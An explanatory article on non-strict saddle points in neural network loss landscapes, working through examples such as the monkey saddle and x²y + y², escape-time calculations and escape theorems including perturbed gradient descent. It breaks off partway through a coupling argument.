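# Non-strict saddle points in neural network loss landscapes, and whether random perturbation can escape them

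## What is a non-strict saddle point?

A non-strict saddle point is a point where a function has zero slope and takes both higher and lower values arbitrarily close by, but where its second derivative is not negative in any direction. Such points matter in deep learning theory because training a neural network means searching for low values of a function of very many variables, using only the local slope. The best-known theorems on how such methods get past saddle points assume that the second derivative is negative in at least one direction, which is not true at a non-strict saddle.

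The function in question is the training loss. A neural network turns an input a into an output f(a; θ), where θ stands for the whole list of the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. The training data pair each input with a desired output b, and the loss measures how far the network misses. Theorists often take the squared loss, as Rawal and DeWeese (2026) do in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*:

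L(θ) = ½ × the average over the data of (f(a; θ) − b)²

For a given data set and network design, L depends only on θ. The graph of L over all values of θ is the loss landscape. Large models have billions of parameters, so nobody can draw their loss landscapes, but two parameters are enough to illustrate everything in this section.

### Slope and curvature

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the other way:

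θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. As η shrinks towards zero, the sequence of steps approaches a smooth curve that solves the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Much of the theory uses this curve, called gradient flow, because it is easier to analyse than a sequence of jumps.

Neither method moves from a point where the gradient is zero, which is called a critical point. A critical point is a local minimum if no point within some small distance has lower loss, and a local maximum if none has higher loss. Otherwise it is a saddle point, and every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains points with lower loss and points with higher loss.

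The usual way to tell these apart is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. It is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. Near a critical point θ₀, Taylor's formula for a small displacement δ reads

L(θ₀ + δ) = L(θ₀) + ∇L(θ₀)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third order and higher.

The gradient term is zero at a critical point. Now take a step of signed length s along a unit eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ:

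L(θ₀ + sv) = L(θ₀) + ½λs² + O(s³)

For small enough s, the s² term outweighs the higher-order terms. If λ is negative, the loss is therefore lower on both sides of θ₀ along v. If λ is positive, the loss is higher on both sides, and if all the eigenvalues are positive, θ₀ is a local minimum.

If λ is zero, the s² term vanishes and the outcome depends on the higher-order terms. The functions x³, x⁴ and −x⁴ all have zero slope and zero second derivative at x = 0, but x⁴ has a minimum there, −x⁴ has a maximum, and x³ has neither. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses x³ and x⁴ to make this point.

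A saddle point is strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, and non-strict if it has none. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022) define the terms this way in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*. A non-strict saddle must have at least one zero eigenvalue, because a critical point whose eigenvalues are all positive is a local minimum.

### Four examples

Each of the following functions has a critical point at the origin, with value zero.

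The function x² − y² has an ordinary saddle at the origin. Its Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 (along x) and −2 (along y), so the surface rises along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis. This saddle is strict because the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, whose eigenvector gives a direction of descent.

At the origin, the Hessian of x³ + y² has eigenvalues 0 (along x) and 2 (along y). Along the x-axis, the function is negative for negative x and positive for positive x, so it falls in one direction from the origin and rises in the other. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and it is non-strict because neither eigenvalue is negative.

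The monkey saddle, x³ − 3xy², is also non-strict, because its Hessian is entirely zero at the origin. In polar coordinates the function is r³cos 3φ, so three valleys alternate with three ridges around the centre. Along the bottom of each valley, the function equals −r³. The name comes from the three valleys, which would fit a monkey's two legs and tail.

The last example, x²y + y², has the same Hessian eigenvalues at the origin as x³ + y², namely 0 and 2, but it is constant along the x-axis, the direction of zero curvature. Near the origin, it does not fall along any other straight line through the origin either. At the point (ps, qs), with q not zero, the function equals q²s² + p²qs³, and the positive s² term dominates for small s. Someone who tested only straight lines might therefore wrongly conclude that the origin is a local minimum.

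It isn't one. Along the parabola y = −x²/2 the function equals −x⁴/2 + x⁴/4 = −x⁴/4, which is negative however close to the origin one looks. Completing the square shows why:

x²y + y² = (y + x²/2)² − x⁴/4

The y² term raises the function whenever y is nonzero, while the x²y term lowers it when y is negative and x is nonzero. For a given x, the function is lowest at y = −x²/2, where it is x⁴/4 below its value at the saddle. It is below the saddle's value only in the thin region between the x-axis and the parabola y = −x². At x = 0.1, this region is only 0.01 wide, and its lowest point is 0.000025 below the saddle.

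A French calculus textbook from the 1880s, by Joseph-Alfred Serret, gave a test for maxima and minima that roughly amounts to checking along straight lines. Giuseppe Peano refuted it with a surface that has a maximum at a point along every line through that point, yet rises from it along a parabola.

### The degree of descent

The examples differ in how quickly the loss falls near the saddle. Let D(r) be the largest drop in loss within distance r of the saddle. If D(r) shrinks like a constant times rᵏ as r goes to zero, then k is the saddle's degree of descent. The degree is 2 at a strict saddle and at least 3 at a non-strict saddle of a smooth loss, where the quadratic term cannot lower the loss.

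| Function | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Type | A way down | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | 2, −2 | strict | the y-axis, as −y² | 2 |
| x³ + y² | 0, 2 | non-strict | the negative x-axis, as −r³ | 3 |
| x³ − 3xy² | 0, 0 | non-strict | three rays, as −r³ | 3 |
| x²y + y² | 0, 2 | non-strict | the parabola y = −x²/2, as −x⁴/4 | 4 |

At distance 0.1, the greatest drop is 0.01 for x² − y², 0.001 for the two cubic saddles and about 0.000025 for x²y + y². At distance 0.01, these drops are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times smaller, respectively. The higher the degree of the drop, the flatter the surroundings of the saddle. Later sections discuss how much this slows gradient descent.

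*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) describes such saddles by the local form −csᵏ along a direction v, with k > 2. This form is convenient, but it assumes that the loss decreases along a straight line from the saddle. The definition through D(r) also covers saddles like x²y + y², where the loss decreases only along curved paths.

A closely related notion comes from Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*. They define a critical point θ₀ as a p-th order local minimum if there are constants C and ε such that

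L(θ) ≥ L(θ₀) − C‖θ − θ₀‖^(p+1) whenever ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε.

Near a p-th order local minimum, the loss may fall, but no faster than the distance raised to the power p + 1. A saddle with degree of descent k is therefore a p-th order local minimum exactly when k is at least p + 1. Despite the name, a p-th order local minimum need not be a local minimum. Anandkumar and Ge's examples are saddles. The monkey saddle is a second-order local minimum but not a third-order one, and x²y + y² is a third-order local minimum but not a fourth-order one.

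Anandkumar and Ge also give a test for p = 3, valid for functions whose third derivatives do not change too abruptly. The gradient must be zero, the Hessian must have no negative eigenvalue, and the third derivative must vanish along every direction of zero curvature. The last condition is needed because a cubic term changes sign when the direction is reversed, so if it is not zero, the function falls on one side. For example, x³ + y² fails the test because its third derivative along the x-axis is 6. For x²y + y² that derivative is zero, so the function passes, even though it has lower values nearby. Those lower values occur where the mixed cubic term x²y outweighs the positive curvature from y², and Anandkumar and Ge prove that a decrease of this kind is at most on the order of the fourth power of the distance.

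### Words that mean different things

The vocabulary in this field is loose, and a reader who moves between papers should check the definitions each time.

"Degenerate" is the most confusing term because papers define it differently. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2025) calls a critical point degenerate if its Hessian has any zero eigenvalue. By this definition, every non-strict saddle is degenerate, but many degenerate saddles are strict. One network saddle in *Hybrid Newton-BFGS high-index saddle dynamics for accelerating saddle-point searches* (2026) has 31 negative, 13 zero and 56 positive eigenvalues, and another, in *Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds* (2026), has five negative, five zero and eight positive. Both papers correctly call these saddles degenerate, even though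 the negative eigenvalues give many clear directions of descent. Anandkumar and Ge use the word more narrowly, for Hessians with some zero eigenvalues and all other eigenvalues of the same sign.

"Order" also has more than one meaning. Furman and colleagues study a model that learns parity (whether the number of ones among n input bits is odd) and find a saddle "of order at least n/2". Their bound on the drop has the power n/2 + 1, so their order is one less than k. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg instead count how many successive derivatives of the function vanish at the point. By that count, x²y + y² has the same order as an ordinary saddle, since in both cases the second derivative is the first that does not vanish. However, x²y + y² has degree of descent 4, while an ordinary saddle has degree 2.

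Definitions of "strict saddle" vary. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) require only a negative eigenvalue, so their definition includes local maxima such as that of −x² − y². Anandkumar and Ge also require a positive eigenvalue. This difference matters little, because a negative eigenvalue gives a way down in either case. The meaning of "saddle" can also vary, even within one book. The robotics textbook introduces a saddle point as one whose Hessian has curvature of both signs, which would exclude every non-strict saddle, yet it also calls the origin of x³ + y² a saddle point.

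A more serious confusion is to take zero eigenvalues as a sign of a saddle, since minima can have them too. The graph of y², as a function of x and y, is a straight valley, and every point on the valley floor is a minimum. At the origin, its Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2. The functions x⁴ + y², x³ + y² and x²y + y² are identical to y² to second order there, so they have the same eigenvalues, but x⁴ + y² has an isolated minimum at the origin and the other two have saddles. Valleys can also curve. The function (x² + y² − 1)² has a whole circle of minima, and at each of them the curvature along the circle is zero.

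In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) note that the Hessians of neural network losses are typically highly singular, meaning that they have many zero eigenvalues, especially when the network has more parameters than its task requires. They add that rounding error makes an exact zero almost impossible to observe in a computation. A clearly negative computed eigenvalue can therefore show that a critical point is not a minimum, but computed eigenvalues alone cannot show that a critical point is a non-strict saddle. That requires higher derivatives or algebra.

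### How saddles became a concern

Researchers long worried that gradient methods would get stuck mainly at local minima with high loss. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argued that saddle points were the deeper difficulty. It drew on results in statistical physics about random functions of many variables. A critical point is a local minimum only if the function doesn't curve downward in any direction, which means that its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. If the signs of the eigenvalues were independent coin tosses, a critical point in 100 dimensions would be a local minimum with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The eigenvalues of a random Hessian are not independent, but nearly all critical points at high values of the function are still saddles, and the share of negative eigenvalues grows with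 the function's value.

Dauphin and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in small networks trained on images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. To locate critical points, they used Newton's method, which jumps to where a quadratic approximation of the loss has zero gradient. The points with higher loss had a larger number of negative eigenvalues, and many eigenvalues were clustered around zero. Frye and colleagues later questioned whether all the points found in 2014 were critical points. Methods of this type can stall where the gradient is not zero but lies in a direction of zero curvature, and the points where they stall show a very similar relation between loss and negative eigenvalues.

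The argument from random functions concerns strict saddles, because a Hessian eigenvalue at a critical point of a random function has zero probability of being exactly zero. Dauphin and colleagues say this about functions of one variable, where a saddle has to look like x³, and they leave saddles with singular Hessians to an appendix. If networks have non-strict saddles, these saddles come from the way a network is built rather than from chance, and above all from the multiplication of weights in one layer by weights in the next.

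## Why can a non-strict saddle trap or delay gradient descent?

A non-strict saddle can trap gradient descent, meaning that the parameters converge to the saddle, or it can only delay it. Some non-strict saddles trap it from half of all nearby starting points. Others trap it from almost none, but the parameters take thousands of times longer to leave than they would at a strict saddle.

### How long the way down takes

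Delay is easier to calculate than trapping, because one coordinate is enough. Suppose that the loss falls along a straight line from the saddle, and that at distance s along this line it is sᵏ/k below its value at the saddle. Here k is the degree of descent, and the division by k only keeps the formulas tidy. Under gradient flow, the parameters move at a speed equal to the slope:

ds/dt = s^(k−1)

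For k = 2 the speed is proportional to the distance, so s grows exponentially from its starting value s₀. It equals s₀eᵗ at time t and reaches 1 at time ln(1/s₀). For k of 3 or more, dividing both sides by s^(k−1) and integrating from s₀ to 1 gives

escape time = (s₀^(−(k−2)) − 1)/(k − 2)

| k | Escape time | From s₀ = 0.1 | From s₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ln(1/s₀) | 2.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1/s₀ − 1 | 9 | 1,000 |
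| 4 | (1/s₀² − 1)/2 | 50 | 500,000 |
| 6 | (1/s₀⁴ − 1)/4 | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |

If the escape time is T, gradient descent with step size η needs roughly T/η steps to escape. With η = 0.01 and T = 500,000, that is about 50 million steps. A larger η reduces the number of steps, but gradient descent becomes unstable along a direction of curvature λ once η exceeds 2/λ.

The escape times differ so much because the relative growth rate, which is the speed divided by the distance, is s^(k−2). At a strict saddle this rate is 1 at any distance, so every doubling of the distance takes the same time, about 0.7. At a saddle with k = 4 the rate is s², which is one millionth at s = 0.001. The first doubling then takes three quarters of the whole escape time, and for k = 6 it takes fifteen sixteenths. Instead of growing exponentially, s follows a power law and is proportional to a negative power of the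 time left before the formula blows up. On a plot, the loss stays flat for most of the run and then drops suddenly.

The time needed to escape a strict saddle grows only logarithmically as the starting distance along the descent direction shrinks. Escape from a distance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes a time of about 230, compared with 10¹⁰⁰ for k = 3. A trajectory that starts with s₀ exactly zero never leaves even a strict saddle, so a fast exit depends on the starting point. *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (2021) studies which trajectories leave a ball of radius ε around a strict saddle within a number of steps of order log(1/ε).

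In neural networks, the power law comes from multiplying weights together. If a network multiplies a chain of r weights, all equal to the same small number w, the gradient for each weight is proportional to w^(r−1), because the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the product of the others. Rawal and DeWeese find that dw/dt is approximately κΓw^(r−1), where κ is the product of any remaining weights, which they hold fixed, and Γ is the correlation between input and desired output. This is the equation above with k = r, except that w changes κΓ times as fast. The delay is logarithmic with two small weights, and each additional small weight raises the power in the delay by one.

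A curved path down cannot avoid the delay either. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the speed. So, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, travelling a distance d while the loss drops by ΔL takes a time of at least d²/ΔL. Suppose the flow starts at distance s₀ from the saddle, with a loss no higher than the saddle's. To reach distance 2s₀, it must travel at least s₀, and the loss can drop by at most a constant times s₀ᵏ on the way. The time is therefore at least a constant times s₀^(−(k−2)), the same power as in the formula for straight lines.

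This bound applies to the parity saddle of Furman and colleagues, where k is at least n/2 + 1 for n input bits. With 32 bits, k is at least 17, and halving the starting distance multiplies the minimum time by about 33,000. Furman and colleagues propose that such saddles make learning extremely slow but don't stop it. That would explain how a problem can be hard for gradient descent in a model where every local minimum is global, under a condition on the size of the weights.

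### Which starting points get trapped

So far, the parameters have started on a path leading down from the saddle. Most nearby starting points are not on such a path, and some lead into the saddle. According to Downhill's *Gradient flows and the Łojasiewicz inequality, with an application to higher-order criticality*, every saddle of a real-analytic function, which includes all polynomials, has at least one gradient-flow path that converges to it. How much this matters depends on how many starting points lead to the saddle.

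Near the strict saddle of x² − y², gradient flow shrinks x and magnifies y, so it converges to the saddle only from starting points where y is exactly zero. These points form a line, which has no area, so a starting point picked at random from the plane has probability zero of lying on it. Theorems on random starting points extend this conclusion to strict saddles in general. The three non-strict examples from the previous section behave differently from one another.

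**x³ + y².** Here gradient flow treats the two coordinates separately:

dx/dt = −3x² and dy/dt = −2y

The y coordinate shrinks exponentially to zero. The x coordinate can only decrease, since −3x² is never positive. From a negative start it moves away from the saddle, but from a positive start x₀ it follows x = x₀/(1 + 3x₀t), which approaches zero and never crosses it. Every start with x above 0 therefore converges to the saddle. These starts make up half the plane, so a random start nearby has an even chance of converging to the saddle, although lower loss lies just across the line x = 0. *Linear Regularizers Enforce the Strict Saddle Property* (Ubl, Yazdani and Hale, 2022) uses a rescaled version of this function to show why non-strict saddles are a problem for first-order methods, which use only the gradient.

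Taking finite steps doesn't change much. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 3ηx, which stays between 0 and 1 as long as x is positive and below 1/(3η). With η = 0.1, gradient descent still converges to the saddle from any starting point between 0 and 3.3. A run that starts further out overshoots to the negative side and escapes, and a run with some noise might also escape.

Many practitioners add a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters to keep the parameters from growing too large. That penalty makes the problem worse here. Ubl and colleagues point out that it makes both Hessian eigenvalues at the origin positive, which turns the saddle into a local minimum. If the penalty is (α/2)(x² + y²), the trapped region grows from x above 0 to x above −α/3.

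**The monkey saddle.** In polar coordinates x³ − 3xy² is r³cos 3φ, and gradient flow becomes

dr/dt = −3r²cos 3φ and dφ/dt = 3r sin 3φ

The angle stays constant only where sin 3φ is zero, which happens along the three ridges and the three valley floors. Everywhere else, it turns away from the nearest ridge and towards the nearest valley floor. If gradient descent starts exactly on a ridge, it slides down into the saddle, with r falling roughly as 1/(3t).

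The path turns before it reaches the centre. Dividing one equation by the other shows that r³sin 3φ is constant along each path. Off the ridges and valley floors this constant is not zero, so r can never fall below r₀|sin 3φ₀|^(1/3), where r₀ and φ₀ are the starting values of r and φ. For example, a path that starts at distance 0.1 and one degree off a ridge comes no closer than 0.037 and then leaves. Only paths that start on the three ridges reach the saddle, and the ridges have zero area.

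Achour and colleagues turn this calculation into a general method. They write the lowest-order part of the loss near a saddle as a power of the distance times a function p of the direction, and study how the direction changes. They prove that trajectories from almost every starting point avoid the saddle if the critical points of p are isolated and p has a direction of negative curvature at each one where it is zero or positive. For the monkey saddle, p is cos 3φ. Its only critical points with nonnegative values are the ridges, which are maxima, so the condition holds. The condition fails for both x³ + y² and x²y + y² because the lowest-order part of each is y², which has minima along the x-axis. What happens there depends on the higher-order terms.

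**x²y + y².** The equations are

dx/dt = −2xy and dy/dt = −x² − 2y

When x is small, it changes slowly, while y moves quickly towards −x²/2, the value that makes dy/dt zero. This puts the parameters close to the bottom of the curved valley. Substituting this y into the first equation gives dx/dt ≈ x³, the escape equation for k = 4. Escaping from a starting point x₀ therefore takes a time of about 1/(2x₀²), which is 5,000 for x₀ = 0.01. For the first 4,950 units of time, x stays below 0.1 and the loss hardly falls.

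Every path that starts on the y-axis, where x is zero, converges to the saddle, and no other path does. When x is positive, the two equations together imply that ln x − y increases at the rate x². If such a path converged to the saddle, ln x would go to minus infinity while y went to zero, so ln x − y would fall without limit, which is impossible because it is increasing. The same argument applies to negative x by symmetry.

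The last column of this table gives the time from distance 0.01 to distance 1 for a start on or near a way down.

| Function | k | Starts that converge to the saddle | Escape time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | 2 | the x-axis | 2.3 |
| x³ + y² | 3 | the half-plane x ≥ 0 | 33 |
| x³ − 3xy² | 3 | three rays | 33 |
| x²y + y² | 4 | the y-axis | 5,000 |

Non-strictness therefore permits trapping but does not imply it. The degree of descent doesn't determine whether a saddle traps gradient descent either, since x³ + y² and the monkey saddle have the same degree but differ in trapping. A saddle that traps more starting points can even cause less delay for the rest. The saddle of x³ + y² traps gradient descent from half the plane, but gradient descent escapes fairly quickly from the other half. The saddle of x²y + y² traps it from almost no starting points, but takes by far the longest to escape.

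### Why such a saddle looks like a minimum

In practice, someone watching a training run sees the loss, the size of the gradient and perhaps an estimate of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue. Near a strict saddle, a negative eigenvalue reveals the saddle even when the gradient is small. For example, at distance 0.01 from the saddle of x² − y² along the y-axis, the gradient has size 0.02 and the smallest eigenvalue is −2.

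At x = 0.01, y = 0, on a path converging to the saddle of x³ + y², the gradient has magnitude 0.0003 and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0.06 and 2. Both eigenvalues stay positive as the path approaches the saddle, so the gradient and curvature look as they would near a minimum. Anandkumar and Ge describe such a saddle as "disguised as a local minimum". They note that an algorithm cannot detect it by checking third derivatives only in directions of zero or negative curvature, because there may be no such direction at the points it visits. Their algorithm therefore includes directions of small positive curvature.

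When a non-strict saddle only delays gradient descent, the Hessian near it can have a negative eigenvalue, but one so small that it is hard to detect. On the valley floor of x²y + y² at x = 0.01, the gradient is about 0.000001 and the smallest eigenvalue is about −0.0003. The function x⁴ + y² has a true minimum at the origin, and at x = 0.01 and y = 0 its gradient is 0.000004 and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.0012. Telling the two cases apart requires the correct sign for the smallest eigenvalue, which is more than a thousand times smaller in magnitude than the other eigenvalue (about 2 in both cases), so a modest estimation error would hide the difference.

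The shape of the loss curve does little to distinguish a non-strict saddle from some minima, because the approach to either can follow a slow power law. On the way into the saddle of x³ + y², the distance to the saddle shrinks like 1/(3t). Near a minimum where the loss rises as Ca⁴ with the distance a, *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) derives a distance of about 1/√(8Ct). The paper offers this slowing as a mechanism for plateaus, but only for a simplified local gradient flow and not as a theorem about training practical networks.

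This makes it hard to show by experiment alone that a saddle has trapped a network. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) mentions a few works in which stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random samples of the data, converged in practice to non-strict saddles instead of minima. But every experiment has a finite length, and a slow escape can look like convergence. For example, a run on x²y + y² that starts in the valley at x = 0.01 and stops after a time of 1,000 ends at about x = 0.011, still moving away from the saddle.

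## What do the escape theorems prove, and what do they assume?

Some escape theorems show that convergence to a strict saddle has probability zero but don't limit the time spent near it, while others bound the number of steps. All of them assume that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at the saddle.

### A random start avoids strict saddles

Lee and colleagues proved the basic result for plain gradient descent. They assume that the loss L has continuous second derivatives and that its gradient is ℓ-Lipschitz, which means that for any two points θ and θ′

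‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ ℓ‖θ − θ′‖

They also assume that the step size η is below 1/ℓ and that the starting point comes from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Under these conditions, gradient descent converges to any given strict saddle θ₀ with probability zero.

The proof treats one step of gradient descent as a map, g(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ). Near θ₀, this map multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector of the Hessian by about 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. This factor is below 1 if λ is positive, 1 if λ is zero, and above 1 if λ is negative.

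The next step uses the centre-stable manifold theorem, a classical result about dynamical systems, which shows that every run that stays close to θ₀ forever lies on a smooth surface through θ₀. The dimension of this surface is the number of factors that are at most 1, so with d parameters and at least one negative eigenvalue, it is at most d − 1. The surface therefore has zero volume, like a line in the plane.

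The last step is to show that few distant starting points lead onto this surface. A run that converges to θ₀ eventually stays in its neighbourhood and so lies on the surface, which means that g carries its starting point onto the surface after some number of steps. Because η is below 1/ℓ, the map g is reversible. If it sent two different points θ and θ′ to the same place, the distance between them would equal η‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖, which is at most ηℓ‖θ − θ′‖ and so smaller than the distance itself, a contradiction. Running such a map backwards keeps sets of zero volume at zero volume, so for each number of steps, the starting points that reach the surface have zero volume. The union of these sets over all numbers of steps is countable and also has zero volume, so a random start has probability zero of landing in it.

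The proof relies on a negative eigenvalue to limit the dimension of the surface. At a non-strict saddle, every factor 1 − ηλ is at most 1, so the "surface" has all d dimensions and fills the neighbourhood. The manifold theorem then does not show which starting points get trapped. The saddles of x³ + y² and x²y + y² have the same eigenvalues, so the argument cannot distinguish them, although the first traps far more starting points.

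Lee and colleagues remark that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. When the Hessian is highly degenerate, deciding whether a critical point is a local minimum can be NP-hard, even for polynomials of degree four. This means no known algorithm does it efficiently for every function.

The theorem also does not guarantee that gradient descent converges. Lee and colleagues show that a bounded run converges to a single point if the loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality, as every real-analytic function does. If all the saddles are also strict, that point is a local minimum with probability one.

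The original result applies to countably many saddles, which includes the case where each is isolated. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removes this restriction by covering the set of strict saddles with countably many small balls. This matters for neural networks because their critical points often form curves or surfaces. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the argument to several other methods, including block coordinate descent, which updates one group of parameters at a time. Both papers still require the saddles to be strict.

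### Avoiding a saddle can take exponentially long

A method that eventually leaves every strict saddle may still take too long to be useful. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a loss in d dimensions on which gradient descent is this slow from ordinary starting points. The loss has 2ᵈ symmetric local minima, and gradient descent passes close to d strict saddles in sequence before it reaches a minimum.

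The delay builds up because the coordinate that leads away from a later saddle shrinks while the run is still near the earlier ones. Suppose, as a simplified example under gradient flow, that at each saddle the outgoing coordinate has curvature −1, the coordinates needed later have curvature +1, and all of them start at distance s₀ from zero. Leaving the first saddle takes time a = ln(1/s₀). Meanwhile the other coordinates shrink by a factor of eᵃ, so leaving the second saddle takes 2a. By then the third coordinate has been shrinking for a total time of 3a, so leaving the third saddle takes 4a. The waiting time doubles at each saddle, and the thirtieth takes more than 500 million times as long as the first.

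For the full construction, Du and colleagues draw the starting point uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. They prove that, with probability one, gradient descent with any step size up to 1/ℓ stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. On the same loss, gradient descent with occasional random perturbations gets within ε of a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵈ. Each perturbation restores the coordinate that had shrunk, so every saddle takes about equally long to escape.

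Du and colleagues took care to avoid artificial starting points. A simpler example on x² − y² also takes exponentially long, but only if the run starts in an exponentially thin band around the x-axis, which they consider unlikely in practice. Their main result also holds with high probability for Gaussian starts. Every saddle along the way is strict, so a long plateau is not in itself evidence of a non-strict saddle.

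### Noise at every step

Two years earlier, Ge, Huang and colleagues had proved in *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) that noise can guarantee escape in polynomial time. Their method adds a random vector of length 1 to the gradient at every step, before multiplying by η. The vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so some of the noise always falls along the direction of descent, where negative curvature amplifies it.

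To bound the time, they need more than a negative eigenvalue at each saddle. Their robust strict-saddle property requires every point θ, critical or not, to satisfy at least one of three conditions, with fixed positive constants:

1. The gradient has norm at least ε.
2. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue is at most −γ.
3. A local minimum lies within distance δ of θ, and all Hessian eigenvalues are at least α within distance 2δ of that minimum.

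If the loss is also bounded and has a Lipschitz gradient and Hessian, the method gets within order √η of a local minimum in about 1/η² steps, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. The proof treats the three cases separately. Where the gradient is large, one step lowers the loss by order η² on average. Near a saddle, the loss falls by order η within about 1/η steps. Near a local minimum, the noise is too weak to push the parameters out again for a long time.

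A non-strict saddle fails all three conditions. It fails the first two because its gradient and its smallest eigenvalue are both zero. The third requires the point to lie in a region where every eigenvalue is at least α, and the saddle has a zero eigenvalue. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out such degenerate cases. It also leaves out flat valleys of minima. Even for their own application, tensor decomposition, they had to design a new objective that meets the definition.

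Their bound also grows at least as fast as d⁴, where d is the number of parameters, according to Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*. For a million parameters, d⁴ is 10²⁴.

### Perturbed gradient descent, step by step

Jin and colleagues reduced this dependence to a power of log d. They assume that the gradient is ℓ-Lipschitz and that the Hessian H is ρ-Lipschitz, so that it changes by at most ρ times the distance between two points. They make no assumption about the saddles, but they also promise less than a local minimum. Their algorithm looks for an approximate second-order stationary point, which is a point θ with

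‖∇L(θ)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min(H(θ)) ≥ −√(ρε)

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue and ε is the accuracy the user asks for. The first inequality requires a small gradient, and the second rules out strongly negative curvature. The square root comes from matching the two tolerances. If the curvature is −γ and the Hessian changes at rate ρ, the curvature takes a distance of at least γ/ρ to return to zero. Over that distance, the slope grows to about γ²/ρ. Setting this equal to ε gives γ = √(ρε).

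The algorithm runs ordinary gradient descent with a step size of order 1/ℓ and adds the following procedure:

1. **Trigger.** If the gradient norm falls below a threshold, and the last perturbation was long enough ago, the algorithm records the current point.
2. **Perturbation.** It moves to a uniformly random point in a small ball around the recorded point.
3. **Waiting time.** It runs gradient descent for a fixed number of steps without further noise.
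4. **Stopping test.** If the loss is not lower than at the recorded point by a required amount, the algorithm stops and returns the recorded point. Otherwise it carries on.

Each setting is a simple expression in ℓ, ρ and ε, multiplied by a correction. The corrections use a small constant c and a logarithmic factor χ, which is the larger of 3 ln(dℓΔ/(cε²P)) and 12. Here Δ is an upper bound on how far the loss can fall from its starting value, and P is the probability of failure that the user accepts.

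| Setting | Main expression | Correction | Main expression for ℓ = ρ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient threshold | ε | √c/χ² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Radius of the ball | ε/ℓ | √c/χ² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Waiting time | ℓ/√(ρε) | χ/c² | 100 steps |
| Required drop in loss | √(ε³/ρ) | c/χ³ | 10⁻⁶ |

With probability at least 1 − P, the algorithm returns an approximate second-order stationary point, and the number of steps is at most of order

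(ℓ(L(θ₀) − L*)/ε²) × log⁴(dℓΔ/(ε²P))

where θ₀ is now the starting point and L* is the lowest value of the loss. This holds for any ε up to ℓ²/ρ. The first factor is the classical bound for plain gradient descent to find a point with gradient norm at most ε, so the guarantee about curvature costs only the logarithmic factor. Squaring the number of parameters, say from a million to a trillion, multiplies the bound by at most 16. A bound proportional to d⁴ would grow by a factor of 10²⁴.

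The first factor is the largest possible total decrease in the loss divided by the average decrease per step. Ignoring the corrections, a step with a gradient above the threshold lowers the loss by about ε²/ℓ. A successful escape lowers it by √(ε³/ρ) in ℓ/√(ρε) steps, which also averages ε²/ℓ per step. The loss can fall by at most L(θ₀) − L* in total, so it can fall at this rate for at most about ℓ(L(θ₀) − L*)/ε² steps. The corrections reduce both rates by a factor proportional to χ⁴, which explains the fourth power of the logarithm.

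In a later version, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) simplified the algorithm so that it adds a little Gaussian noise at every step, with no trigger, waiting time or stopping test. The bound is the same up to logarithmic factors, but it guarantees only that the run visits an approximate second-order stationary point at least once. After twice as many steps, half of the points visited qualify, so a randomly chosen one qualifies with constant probability. If the algorithm has only noisy estimates of the gradient, the number of steps grows like 1/ε⁴ when those estimates vary smoothly with the parameters and like d/ε⁴ otherwise.

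### Why nearly every perturbation works

The bound depends on showing that a run started from a random point in the ball is very unlikely to get stuck. This is hard to show directly because the set of starting points that lead to getting stuck can have a complicated curved shape. Jin and colleagues avoid describing this set by comparing two runs, a technique called coupling.

Suppose the recorded point has a small gradient and smallest eigenvalue −γ, with γ at least √(ρε), and let e be the corresponding eigenvector. Two runs of gradient descent start in the ball, at points that differ only along e, by a distance w. Suppose both get stuck, meaning that neither lowers the loss by the required amount during the waiting time.

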